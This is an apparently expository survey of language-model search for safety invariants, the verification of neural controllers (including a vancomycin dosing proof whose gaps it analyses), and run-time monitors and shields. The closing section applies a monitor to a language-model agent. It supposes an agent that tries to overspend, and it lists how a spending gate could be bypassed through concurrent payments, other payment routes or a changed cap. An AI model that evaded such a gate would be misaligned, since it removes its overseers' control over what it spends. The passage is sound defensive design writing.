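Their program follows the CEGIS loop, but it gets candidate barriers from a language model instead of a training run. Before calling an SMT solver, the program tests each candidate at 5,000 sampled states, which can expose a bad guess quickly. It also looks for a similar system that it has already solved and shows the model that system's barrier as an example.

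| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Some of the paper's systems are easy. In one, every step shrinks the distance from the origin a hundredfold, so any circle around the origin that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones is a valid barrier. In another, the controller can change each of the four state variables directly and without limit.

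The proofs also differ in strength. SMT solvers often cannot handle functions such as sines, in which case the program may replace them with Taylor polynomials. A proof that uses these polynomials applies to the original system only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

*LLM2Cert* requires an exact proof of every condition, either an SMT solver's "unsatisfiable" verdict or a proof that Lean has checked. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5, may propose up to five candidates for each problem. Of the benchmark's 105 problems, 80 come from earlier papers, and the other 25 are new or are harder versions of known systems, for example with more variables or limits on the controls. The system solved 81 of the 105.

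| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Show that given starting states never lead to unsafe ones | 45 of 54 |
| Find an invariant set that avoids the unsafe states | 7 of 13 |
| Show that a resting point is stable | 21 of 26 |
| Show that given starting states lead to the resting point | 8 of 12 |

One of the safety problems has two state variables, each with its own control limited to values between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must not come within 1 of the point (2, 2). In the form used here, where negative values mean safe, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed

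*h* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1

with a controller that pushes each variable toward zero by *x*/(1 + *x*²). The invariant region is therefore a disc of radius 1. SMT solvers proved that the controls stay within their limits, that the starting states lie inside the disc and that the unsafe states lie outside it.

The system still had to prove that *h* decreases everywhere on the edge of the disc. This condition contains a cosine, and the solver timed out after 30 seconds, so the system used Lean instead. The model's first proof misnamed a known result, its second misapplied a result, and Lean accepted the third. That proof shows that, on the edge, the controller lowers *h* at a rate of at least 1 and the rest of the motion raises it at a rate of at most 0.7, so *h* falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

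Across the 81 solved problems, SMT solvers proved 253 conditions and Lean checked the other 43. Lean was needed where the equations were not polynomials, since SMT solvers alone could verify only 18 of the 40 solutions of that kind.

Requiring exact proofs also changes how older methods compare. Between them, five earlier programs could accept 51 of the problems. They reported 19 successes under their own rules, which sometimes left out a region around the origin or tolerated small violations. Only 11 of the 19 passed an exact recheck. The system in *LLM2Cert* solved 40 of the same 51 problems but missed two that the earlier programs had solved.

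Published systems and their barriers may also appear in a model's training data. A remembered barrier is as valid as a new one, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. The system solved 66 of the 80 problems from earlier papers and 15 of the other 25. Many of those 25 were deliberately made harder, so the difference in success rates does not show how much memory helped.

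### Loops in ordinary software

In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) tested language models on ordinary programs, whose loops do not involve physics. They used 210 problems for which earlier work had found an invariant. They counted a problem as solved if any of 50 tries succeeded, which is reasonable because Z3 can identify the correct answer. GPT-4o solved 40 percent of the problems. Instructions on how to construct an invariant raised this to 49 percent, and the best setup, which also included worked examples, reached 78 percent.

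Preservation, the only obligation that involves the loop body, was the hardest to meet. When Akhond and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a formula that had to meet just one of the three obligations, it succeeded in 45 percent of cases for initialization, 40 percent for safety and 15 percent for preservation.

The models also made little use of error reports. They repaired at most 16 percent of incorrect invariants when given Z3's explanation of what was wrong. *LLM2Cert* reports much better results for repairing proofs, but those results depended on the form of the report. The first Lean proof failed for 26 conditions. The model repaired 1 of these proofs when told only that it had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when the system identified the type of error, its location and what remained to be proved. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the form of the report can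 explain only part of the gap between their results.

Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, also get some value from wrong guesses. If a model proposes several conditions joined by "and", their program separates them, keeps those the verifier ESBMC can prove, and combines these with later guesses. With an open-weight model running on a single local machine, the program solved 431 of 499 problems in C. For 75 problems it needed no language model, because a systematic search through simple comparisons between variables and constants was enough.

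The two software studies suggest that a small model's success depends heavily on the surrounding program. Akhond and colleagues dropped the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because it never gave an answer in the required format. Pirzada and colleagues solved 342 problems with a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, or 307 without the systematic search. The two studies used different problems, however, and the totals may include some that ESBMC could decide without the model.

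### From short formulas to trained networks

The controllers in these tests are mostly short formulas, and the model usually designs the controller and its barrier together. *LLM2Cert* tells the model to prefer constant or linear controllers. The 32 systems without controls in the collection by Taheri and colleagues are closer to the case of a finished controller, because the model cannot change their motion, but a few lines of equations also define that motion.

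The tests therefore do not show that a language model can find an invariant for an arbitrary trained network. A model can recognise a cycle or a resting point in two equations, but there is no similar way to read thousands of weights. Checking a proposed invariant would also be harder. General-purpose SMT solvers already failed on Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control network, although numerical search has found invariants for some fixed networks. Newer language models than those tested may well score higher on the same problems, but those scores would not show whether they can find invariants for arbitrary trained networks.

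The compositional method is a way to avoid both difficulties. A language model could find the invariant and a control envelope for the plant, and a network verifier could then check that the trained network stays within the envelope. Of the five proofs by Kabra and colleagues, only the one for the chemical reactor covers a trained network without this check.

The predator-prey solution shows how this plan can fail. Its envelope allows Angel only one action in each state. With 350 prey and 16 predators, she must add exactly 50 prey and 4 predators. A trained network that added 50.01 prey would fail the check, and the populations would leave *J* because Angel cannot remove animals.

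A more generous envelope is possible. The quantity

*g* ln *x* − *dx* + *a* ln *y* − *by*

stays constant as the populations evolve, so its value determines which cycle they follow. The envelope could allow any release that puts the populations on a cycle that stays above both minimums. The department could then do nothing more and remain safe forever. In the example, a network that added 50 prey could add anywhere from 1 to 7 predators. The invariant would consist of these safe cycles, together with any permitted starting states from which a release can reach one.

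GPT-5's analysis of the game already contained this quantity, but the system returned the narrow envelope because the hint was to find the resting point. But the wider envelope contains logarithms, so polynomial methods such as Mosaic could check a network against it only with an approximation that has a proven error bound.

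## What people still supply

Computers can search for an invariant, and a prover can check the result, but a safety proof has other ingredients. A recent proof shows where they come from. It concerns a controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. A neural network chooses each dose, and the theorem is that the drug's concentration never exceeds a limit *L*, however many doses the network gives. Two 2026 papers describe the work, *Vancomycert* and the paper in which Daggitt and colleagues connect Vehicle to four theorem provers.

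### The parts of the proof

The network's inputs are the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It learned from 50 simulated patients, for whom a hand-written rule set a dose every 12 hours over 24 days.

| Part | Supplied by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit *L* | people | nothing in the proof |
| One-compartment drug model | people, from a pharmacology reference | nothing in the proof |
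| The patient's constants | people, as settings | Vehicle, but only that they are positive and that two of them differ |
| Dosing interval | people | nothing; the proof assumes it is long enough |
| Invariant | people | Rocq |
| Network specification ψ | people | Rocq, which checks that ψ implies safety |
| Network weights | training | Marabou, which checks that they satisfy ψ |
| System proof, about 1,200 lines | people | Rocq |
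| Marabou's verdict | Marabou | nothing; Rocq accepts it as an axiom |

### The condition on each dose

The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume *V*. A swallowed dose *D* enters the blood at a rate set by the constant *kₐ*, and the body removes it at a rate set by *kₑ*. At time *t* after the dose, it contributes

*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* · *kₐ* / (*V*(*kₐ* − *kₑ*)) · (e^(−*kₑt*) − e^(−*kₐt*))

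to the level. This contribution rises while absorption outpaces removal, and then falls. Its rate of change is zero at the time to peak, which is

*t*\* = ln(*kₐ*/*kₑ*) / (*kₐ* − *kₑ*)

The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written *κD*, where *κ* depends only on the patient's constants.

Suppose the level is *c* when the network chooses a dose, and every earlier dose is past its peak. What remains of those doses can only decline from *c*, and the new dose adds at most *κD*. The total therefore stays within the limit if

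*c* + *κN*(*x*) ≤ *L*

This is the network specification ψ, which applies to every level from 0 to *L* and to all patient data within stated ranges. The exponentials appear only inside *κ*, which is a fixed number for each patient, so ψ is linear and Marabou can check it.

The invariant is that the level is at most *L* and every earlier dose is past its peak. ψ keeps the level within *L* after the new dose. If the dosing interval is at least *t*\*, the new dose is also past its peak by the next decision, so the invariant holds again. The bound covers every moment after a dose, so the level also stays within *L* between decisions.

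In the file that Daggitt and colleagues exported to Rocq, *kₐ* is 4.5, *kₑ* is 3.5, *V* is 10 and *L* is 30. This makes *κ* about 0.0415. The network may give up to 723 units when the blood contains no drug, and up to 241 when the level is 20.

An example with rounder numbers shows why the interval matters. Suppose the body removes half of the drug in its blood every 6 hours and absorbs half of what remains in the gut every 3 hours. A dose then peaks after 6 hours. With a limit of 30, the network may first give a dose that will peak at 30. An hour later the level is only 11.7, so ψ would allow a second dose with a peak of 18.3. Five hours after that, the level is about 48, because the reading of 11.7 did not include the drug still in the gut.

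Daggitt and colleagues think hospitals could plausibly restrict the interval in this way, but the necessary interval depends on the patient. According to the US drug label, *Vancomycin Injection* (FDA, 2021), vancomycin has a half-life of 4 to 6 hours in patients with normal kidneys and 7.5 days in patients without kidney function. In the example, a half-life of 7.5 days would move the peak from 6 hours to about 18 hours. A dose every 12 hours would then violate the theorem's assumption.

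### Drug that the theorem leaves out

The theorem allows a patient to start with some drug in the blood, at any level *c*₀ up to *L*. The network uses *c*₀ to choose the first dose. For each later dose, it receives the total

*C*(*D*₀, *t*) + *C*(*D*₁, *t* − interval) + *C*(*D*₂, *t* − 2 × interval) + …

over the doses given so far. This sum does not contain *c*₀. The drug present at the start affects the first dose and then disappears from the calculation, although it is still in the patient. Neither paper mentions this. It is an original observation, based on the definitions that both papers print, including the Rocq code.

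The omission can let the patient exceed the limit while the theorem remains true. This example uses the same constants as the last one, a limit of 30 and a dose every 12 hours. The patient starts at 24 because of earlier treatment, and that drug is past its peak. The network always gives the largest dose ψ allows, so the first dose has a peak of 6. After 12 hours the theorem's total is 4.5, and the second dose may have a peak of 25.5.

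| Hours | Starting drug | First dose | Second dose | Total in the theorem | Level in the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | | 0 | 24 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | | 6 | 18 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 18 | 3 | 2.6 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.1 |

A patient who starts at 30 receives nothing at first and reaches about 34 after the second dose. If the same patient has no kidney function and the doses are 24 hours apart, which is a long enough interval, the patient reaches about 55. With the constants in the exported file, less than 0.1 percent of the starting drug remains after one interval, so running that example would hardly reveal the problem.

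The danger in practice depends on where the network gets its reading. If software calculates the level from a record of the doses, as in the theorem, the patient can exceed the limit. A system in which a laboratory measures the blood is safer, though it is not the one in the theorem. The reading after 12 hours is then 10.5, and ψ requires the network to leave room for all of it.

The repair is to add *c*₀e^(−*kₑt*) to the total to account for the starting drug. The same induction then works without changing ψ or the network. The induction still requires the starting drug to be past its peak. A hospital could also restrict who starts treatment. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a trial at two Belgian hospitals that required a gap of at least 48 hours after any earlier vancomycin treatment. With a half-life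 of 6 hours, 0.4 percent of the drug remains after 48 hours.

For the first dose in the written proof, ψ gives *c*₀ + *C*(*N*(*c*₀), *t*) ≤ *L*. The proof then drops *c*₀, which is valid because removing a non-negative number from the left side cannot break the inequality. Rocq therefore accepts the step, but a reader might ask why a theorem about the patient's drug level doesn't need to include the drug already in the body.

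### The model and the treatment

The model describes a drug that patients swallow. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, and according to the FDA label, swallowed doses are not effective against infections of the blood, bones or lungs. Doctors treat those infections by infusing the drug into a vein, so its level in the blood peaks when the infusion ends. The argument would also work for infusions, because that peak is also proportional to the dose, but the formula for *C* would have to change. *Vancomycert* suggests using the method for any oral drug, and a drug that the gut absorbs well would be a better fit than vancomycin.

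The constants do not fit vancomycin either. The exported file sets the dosing interval to 2 but gives no unit of time. If 2 units are the 12 hours for which *Vancomycert* trained its network, the half-life is only 1.2 hours. If the unit is a day, the half-life is a realistic 4.8 hours, but the patient gets a dose every two days. The Rocq proof works for any suitable constants, so the constants are easy to correct once someone notices the problem.

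The limit itself is a more serious problem. *Vancomycert* gives levels in millimoles per litre, but 30 millimoles per litre would be about 43 grams per litre, roughly 700 times the peak after a standard infusion. A limit of 30 milligrams per litre would be plausible. But Deschepper links kidney injury to exposure over 24 hours, which is the level added up over time. The risk rises at 600 mg·h/L or more, and doctors in the trial aimed for 400 to 600.

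A constant level of 29 mg/L satisfies the theorem but gives an exposure of 696, which is too high. A standard infusion of 1 gram every 12 hours peaks at about 63 mg/L, more than twice the limit, yet its exposure is within the target range, at roughly 480 when interpolated from the levels on the FDA label. Lowering the limit to 25 mg/L would rule out exposures above 600 but would still exclude the standard infusion.

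The theorem sets no lower limit on vancomycin, so a network that gave almost none would satisfy ψ, even though too little can leave an infection untreated. The team has not evaluated the network's clinical quality, because the aim was to show that a trained network can meet the specification.

Some patients also fall outside the ranges that Marabou checked. ψ covers weights from 50 to 100 kg and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The 155 patients in Deschepper's trial weighed between 41 and 141 kg, and 16 of them had febrile neutropenia (a fever with a shortage of certain white blood cells) or a similar infection. A patient's white cell count can also leave the range during treatment, and ψ then places no limit on the dose.

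The network in the theorem receives the exact drug level, whereas the proof for the crosswind car allows for sensor error. If a blood test can read too low by up to *E*, the peak from a new dose can safely be at most *L* − *E* minus the reading, and once the reading exceeds *L* − *E*, this argument cannot show that any dose is safe. A test that reads too high leads to smaller doses. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients*, note reports that a widely used test does read too high. Results also take time, and in Deschepper's trial the median delay between taking a sample and adjusting the dose was more than four hours.

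In the model both papers use, adding up the doses separately gives the exact level, because the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug per hour. It removes as much from two separate amounts of 10 as from a single amount of 20. Both papers state that the sum overestimates the level because the body removes drug faster when the total is higher. An overestimate would provide some extra safety, but the model has no such margin.

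The model also assumes that *kₑ* stays constant throughout treatment. Kidney damage, which the limit is meant to prevent, lowers *kₑ* and would make subsequent doses peak later and higher than ψ predicts.

### Between the solver and the prover

The specification that Marabou checked differs slightly from ψ, because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. To prove that a level is at most *L*, a solver must search for one strictly above *L*. The team therefore required the level to stay strictly below *L*, so that Marabou could search for one equal to or above *L*. But if the level is already *L*, no dose, even zero, can meet this requirement.

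They solved this by dividing the range. The strict version of ψ applies up to 99 percent of the limit. From there to the limit, the network's output must be less than 0.001, and any output that small counts as zero. They also replaced the requirement that doses not be negative with a strict one, so the network's output must always be positive. At exactly *L*, a positive dose would violate the original ψ by a medically trivial amount, so the exact theorem requires software that turns these tiny outputs into zero.

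A mistake in the settings could also pass every check. Daggitt and colleagues print a command that sets *kₐ* to 3.5 and *kₑ* to 4.5, but their exported file swaps these values. Each pair gives a true theorem about a different patient. With the values in the command, ψ allows a first dose of up to 930 units. In a patient with the values in the file, that dose would peak at about 38.6, well above the limit of 30.

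### What a search could replace

An automated search could supply the parts that Rocq checks. The invariant is short, and numerical methods and language models have found harder ones. Language models have also written proofs for other provers, so much of the 1,200-line proof may not need a person. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a verified checker that could partly replace the trust in Marabou.

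Whether people must supply the network specification is less certain. Teuber and colleagues derive theirs from an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Here, the envelope would allow any dose that keeps *c* + *κD* within the limit, and their method would return ψ. A search could look for the envelope too, but safety alone is a poor criterion, because "always give zero" is enough to prove the theorem but useless as treatment. The search would also need a measure of how much freedom the specification leaves, and someone has to decide which freedoms matter to patients.

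### What no loop obligation can check

The three obligations of the loop rule only relate formulas to one another, so proving them cannot establish whether the safety property describes the harm, the plant model describes the patient's body, the disturbance bounds are wide enough, or the starting states include everyone who will receive treatment.

The vancomycin proof has a problem in each of these places. It limits the level instead of the exposure, models the doses as swallowed, allows no measurement error and does not track the starting drug. A better invariant would not fix any of these problems. The crosswind car's proof also depends on people. Someone chose 1 as the largest shift in the wind, and a larger shift could push the car off the road without contradicting the theorem.

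Other formal checks can catch some of these errors. For example, an engineer could try to prove in Rocq that the total at time zero equals the starting level. Under the printed definitions this total is always 0, so the proof would fail for any patient who starts with drug in the blood. A program that tracked units would have flagged the limit of 30 millimoles per litre. Such tests are worth adding, but someone has to think of them, and passing them shows only that the model has the properties tested.

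### Drafts by language models

Language models can draft these parts as well. A language model given the drug label might have flagged swallowed doses as a problem, and it could propose tests like the one at time zero. It may do both better than many people. A prover can reject a bad invariant within minutes, but every proof can succeed even when the drug model is wrong, so validating the draft requires evidence from outside the proof.

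| Draft | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Drug model and constants | blood levels of patients whose data did not shape the model |
| Safety limit | rates of kidney injury and of failed treatment at different exposures |
| Disturbance bounds | comparisons with a more accurate blood test, and records of delays |
| Starting states | records of who actually receives treatment, and of what they received before |

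Human drafts often fail such tests. Xu and colleagues tested three published one-compartment models on 30 intensive-care patients in China. None met all their criteria, which included an average error of at most 30 percent. The sample had only 46 blood levels, and one model could be tested on just 15 of them. *Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring, Clinical Outcomes and Population Pharmacokinetic Model Evaluation*, a study of newborns, found that a model rated among the best in an earlier evaluation was among the worst for the study's patients, many of whom were extremely premature.

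Deschepper's trial is an example of stronger evidence. The team chose a drug model built from 2,554 patients' data because it had performed well on past records from the two hospitals. They then randomly assigned 155 patients to standard care or to doses that pharmacists calculated with the model and blood tests. Two to three days after treatment began, 72.4 percent of the model group had drug exposure in the target range, compared with 47.3 percent of the standard care group. The rate of kidney injury was 9.1 percent in both groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of 8 percentage points in either direction.

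The model would need the same evidence no matter who wrote it. A second language model could review the first one's draft and find mistakes, but if both learned from the same literature, their agreement would be weak evidence about patients at a new hospital. A machine could also run much of the testing if it had access to real measurements.

A lower safety limit protects more kidneys but leaves more infections undertreated. Both risks can be estimated from data, and a language model can set out the options, but doctors, patients and regulators still have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

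## Run-time checks and controllers beyond the proof

Even if Marabou had failed to prove the vancomycin network's specification, the hospital's software could calculate *c* + *κD* for each dose *D* that the network proposes, and withhold the dose if the result exceeds *L*. This check needs the same drug model and invariant as the proof, but it doesn't require verifying the network.

A program that tests each action in this way is a *run-time monitor*, and the action it substitutes is the *fallback*. Engineers call the combination a shield, or a Simplex architecture when a complete backup controller takes over. Al-Eryani (2026) notes in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that engineers using such designs verify only the fallback and the switching condition, which are both small, and not the learned policy. The fallback doesn't have to do the network's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring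 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental because a simple controller that only keeps the system safe is much easier to verify.

For the braking car, the monitor can use the test that guards acceleration in the envelope. At 10 m/s with 20 metres to go, the network outputs a command to accelerate, which needs 25.4 metres, so the monitor brakes instead. A second later the car is 12.5 metres from the barrier at 5 m/s. Accelerating now needs 10.9 metres, so the monitor would allow it. Each test takes a few arithmetic operations, however large the network is.

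### Why the monitored loop stays safe

Let *C*(*x*, *u*) be the allowed-action formula that Teuber and colleagues check in advance, and *b*(*x*) the fallback in state *x*. The monitored controller is

*G*(*x*) = *N*(*x*) if *C*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) is true, and *b*(*x*) otherwise

If the envelope allows the fallback in every state of *J*, it also allows *G*(*x*) there. The envelope's proof shows that an allowed action keeps the system in *J* until the next decision, when the same argument applies. The system therefore stays safe for any number of cycles, even if *N* picks its actions at random.

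This argument has three conditions.

**Every state of *J* needs a fallback.** Braking is a valid fallback for the car because it preserves *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*. In the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, the fallback is to brake when the other car is in front and to accelerate when it is behind. Their proofs cover only one other car, and a car with traffic close in front and behind might have no action that keeps it safe from both. Some systems have no proof that a safe fallback always exists. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a feasible fallback exists. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when no manoeuvre passes its test, and the paper acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a manoeuvre that passed.

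The monitor needs a trustworthy estimate of the state. Suppose the distance sensor can read up to 1 metre too high. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 25 metres from the barrier, the sensor may read 26 metres, and the monitor then allows acceleration. A second later the car has 14 metres left but needs 14.4 to stop, so it hits the barrier at 2 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible error from the reading before the test prevents this, but only if the error has a known bound. It may not have one if, for instance, an attacker can falsify the readings.

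**A plant that behaves as modelled.** A wrong drug model would mislead the monitor as easily as it misleads the proof.

A single fault can also defeat several safeguards at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback.

### Learning under a monitor

Engineers first used such monitors with ordinary control software and later extended them to neural networks. They are especially useful while a system is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, so an unprotected car would have to crash many times before it learned to avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a shield that gives the learner only safe actions to choose from at each step, so the safety guarantee doesn't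 depend on how quickly the learner improves.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) connected this idea to proofs about hybrid programs. Their method, *justified speculative control*, uses two tests derived from a proved model. The controller monitor checks whether the envelope allows an action. The model monitor checks whether the plant's last movement agrees with the differential equations. As long as the movement agrees, the learner may choose only among allowed actions. They use the loop invariant to prove that every state the learner visits is safe if the model is accurate.

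The theorem assumes that the learner observes the whole state. If the envelope allows no action, the mathematical learning process ends, but a real car would still be moving.

The method was tested on a simple cruise-control problem with 12,848 starting states from which a crash was avoidable. The table shows how the trained controllers performed from those states. "Steady" means that the car neither crashed nor lost the car in front.

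| Training steps | Crashes, no monitor | Crashes, monitor | Steady, no monitor | Steady, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,644 | 0 | 42 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 10,462 | 0 | 95 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 10,492 | 0 | 72 | 473 |

The monitor eliminated crashes, but even after 100,000 steps the monitored car fell behind from 12,375 of the starting states. The proof accounted for the car's safety, but the controller still had to learn to drive well, and this one learned poorly.

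When the model monitor fails, the proof no longer applies, so the algorithm lets the learner try any action. This is why it is called "speculative." A second experiment gave encouraging results, though no theorem guarantees them. The cars' relative position jumped by 2 units with a probability of 5 percent, and the controllers trained with the monitor crashed from at most 7 starting states, compared with more than 10,000 for the others.

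Prebet and colleagues used a simulator that differed so much from the proved model that a strict model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a weaker test of whether the current state lies in the invariant. The shield worked well in their simulations, but because the simulator did not match the proved model, this is experimental evidence and not a proof.

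They also distinguish two ways for a monitor to intervene. It can replace a forbidden action with the fallback, or it can choose the allowed action that the network ranks highest. Suppose a car at 10 m/s has 22 metres to go, and its network ranks accelerating above coasting and coasting above braking. Replacing the forbidden acceleration with the fallback makes the car brake. If the envelope includes coasting, which needs 20 metres, the second method lets the car coast.

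### When the invariant itself is unproved

A monitor can also help when a trained barrier function is too hard to verify. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe a monitor that, at each step, computes a region containing every state the system can reach within a look-ahead period and checks the barrier's conditions only there. The monitor needs limits on the controller's outputs but no access to the controller.

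They tried this on a satellite approaching another satellite, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, an ordinary verifier returned no result within two hours. The run-time checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second look-ahead. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead, and in 164 with a 20-second one. A longer look-ahead finds more faults in the barrier, but it also encloses more states that the satellite would never have reached, so some warnings may be unnecessary.

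A check that raises no warning covers only the look-ahead period. Safety over unbounded operation still depends on a fail-safe that works from wherever the satellite is when a warning comes. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may react too late if the system is already near the edge of the invariant set. To guarantee *h* seconds of warning with an observation every *ε* seconds, each check must look 2*ε* + *h* seconds ahead and finish within *ε* seconds. A low average run time doesn't ensure that every check meets this deadline.

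### Controllers with memory

The networks verified so far compute their action from the current inputs alone. A *recurrent* network also carries numbers from one decision to the next. If *m* is this memory and *M* the rule that updates it, preservation becomes

*J*(*x*, *m*) → *J*(*F*(*x*, *N*(*x*, *m*)), *M*(*x*, *m*))

so *J* must describe the memory as well as the plant. The crosswind car is a small example. Its controller uses the previous sensor reading *s*, which is why its invariant includes the condition |*s* − *p*| ≤ 0.25.

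If the memory *m* is large, an engineer could use a verifier to try to prove that the network's action is allowed for every possible value of *m*. This avoids having to describe the memory, but the proof may fail because of values that never occur. A monitor avoids this problem because it tests only the state and the proposed action.

The monitor may need memory, however, when safety depends on something that current measurements don't show. For example, a blood test doesn't measure the drug still in a patient's gut, so the monitor must store the time of the last dose. In the highway proof, the invariant includes the time since the controller last ran.

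Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a more elaborate example. A train must stop before a fixed point on a track whose slope nobody knows in advance. The slope adds an unknown acceleration *f*(*x*) at position *x*, which changes by at most *k* per metre. A measurement gives an upper bound *y* on *f*(*x*) at the train's current position. As the train moves on at speed *v*, the bound becomes out of date, so the model raises it continuously:

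*y*′ = *kv*

This keeps *y* ≥ *f*(*x*) true between measurements, and that condition is part of the invariant. If *k* is 0.001 and the train travels at 20 m/s, the bound loosens by 0.02 m/s² every second until a new measurement tightens it. With a tighter bound, the shield can let the train brake later.

### Networks that keep learning

After each training update, even a compositional proof needs a new check of ψ. The check can take minutes or hours, so this approach suits occasional updates better than continuous learning.

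With a monitor in place, the network's weights can change after every decision without a new proof, because the induction for *G* does not assume that *N* is the same function in every cycle. The proof covers the network only together with its monitor, so if someone removes the monitor after training, the network needs its own verification.

Learning can also improve the plant model. In the framework of Feng and colleagues, the system measures unknown quantities as it runs, and the shield becomes more permissive as the bounds on them tighten. Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit *ε* on the sum of these chances, and each update adds to the sum. A hundred updates with a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ each would add 10⁻⁶. Feng and colleagues prove that a run of any length is safe with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Once the sum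 reaches *ε*, the bounds stop changing but the guarantee remains.

This framework requires the learner to choose which measurements to combine before it sees their values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that happen to justify bolder driving, and the calculated probabilities would be wrong.

Larger discrepancies may require a different set of equations. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore changes the differential equations, the control program and the proof together.

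Sometimes the surroundings change instead, for example when a new obstacle appears. The old invariant may then contain unsafe states. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old controller and barrier everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box they adjust the barrier's last layer, then the controller if necessary, and retrain both only if that fails. They also check that the barrier's value does not rise when the system enters or leaves the box.

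In the results they tabulate for the first three obstacles on each of four systems, repairing and checking took between 11 seconds and about 15 and a half minutes. Retraining everything usually failed within two hours. They also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs of one system with three new obstacles:

| | Shield | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1,354 | none |
| Total computing time | 573 s | 96 s |
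| Successful runs | 97% | 100% |

With one obstacle, the shield used 270 seconds of computing time over 200 runs and the repair took 68 seconds, so repair would take less computing time than the shield after about 50 runs. But until the repair is finished, the machine must stop or rely on a shield.

### Camera input

A network that steers by camera receives an image that depends on the state *x* and on many other things, such as light, weather and dirt on the lens. If *z* stands for all of these and *R*(*x*, *z*) is the resulting image, the condition to check is

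*J*(*x*) → *C*(*x*, *N*(*R*(*x*, *z*)))

for every *x* and every *z*. The envelope is unchanged, but nobody has an exact formula for *R*. A proof could use a simplified camera model, and would then apply only to images that the model can produce.

A monitor does not need *R* if it can measure *x* another way. For example, a monitor with radar for distance and a wheel sensor for speed can test a camera-driven car's actions without examining any image. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the earlier monitors as working on a *symbolic* state, meaning named quantities such as position and speed.

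If the camera is the only sensor, another program has to extract those quantities from the image. The monitor can allow for an error in them, as it did for the distance sensor, but the size of that error is usually estimated from test images rather than proved. Using the same camera for the network and the monitor is also risky, because if fog hides the barrier, the network may accelerate and the monitor may allow it. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) called for safety specifications for vision systems in particular domains, which would at least state what the image-processing program has to get right.

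Statistical monitoring is a weaker alternative. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a monitor accumulates evidence that a learned barrier is failing. One test used a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe set in 83 of 180 runs with deliberate faults. With it, the arm stops and locks its joints when the evidence passes a threshold. According to the paper, such stops can also interrupt normal runs, and a stricter threshold makes this less common but gives less protection.

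### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or making a payment. Its surroundings are largely people, organisations and other software. There are usually no adequate equations for how these behave, and without them the preservation condition lacks its function *F*. Some parts of the surroundings, however, follow exact rules.

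Suppose an agent may spend at most *L*, and every payment must pass through a gate that records the total spent so far, *s*. The gate approves a payment *q* only if 0 ≤ *q* ≤ *L* − *s*, and otherwise declines it. As a hybrid program, with *q* := \* for the agent's proposal, the safety claim is

0 ≤ *s* ≤ *L* → [(*q* := \*; ((?(0 ≤ *q* ≤ *L* − *s*); *s* := *s* + *q*) ∪ ?(*q* < 0 or *q* > *L* − *s*)))\*] *s* ≤ *L*

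The invariant is 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *L*. The gate's test ensures that an approved payment preserves it, and a declined payment changes nothing. The proof holds for any proposal, so it covers every agent, including one that is trying to overspend.

The conditions for a monitor still apply. The gate can always decline a payment, but *s* must be accurate. With a cap of 100, two simultaneous payments of 60 could both pass if the gate reads *s* = 0 for each before recording either. The gate must also handle later charges, such as subscription renewals, and the agent must have no other way to pay and be unable to change *L*. These are ordinary software requirements that programmers know how to test and can sometimes prove, but even when they are met, the cap does not control what the agent buys.

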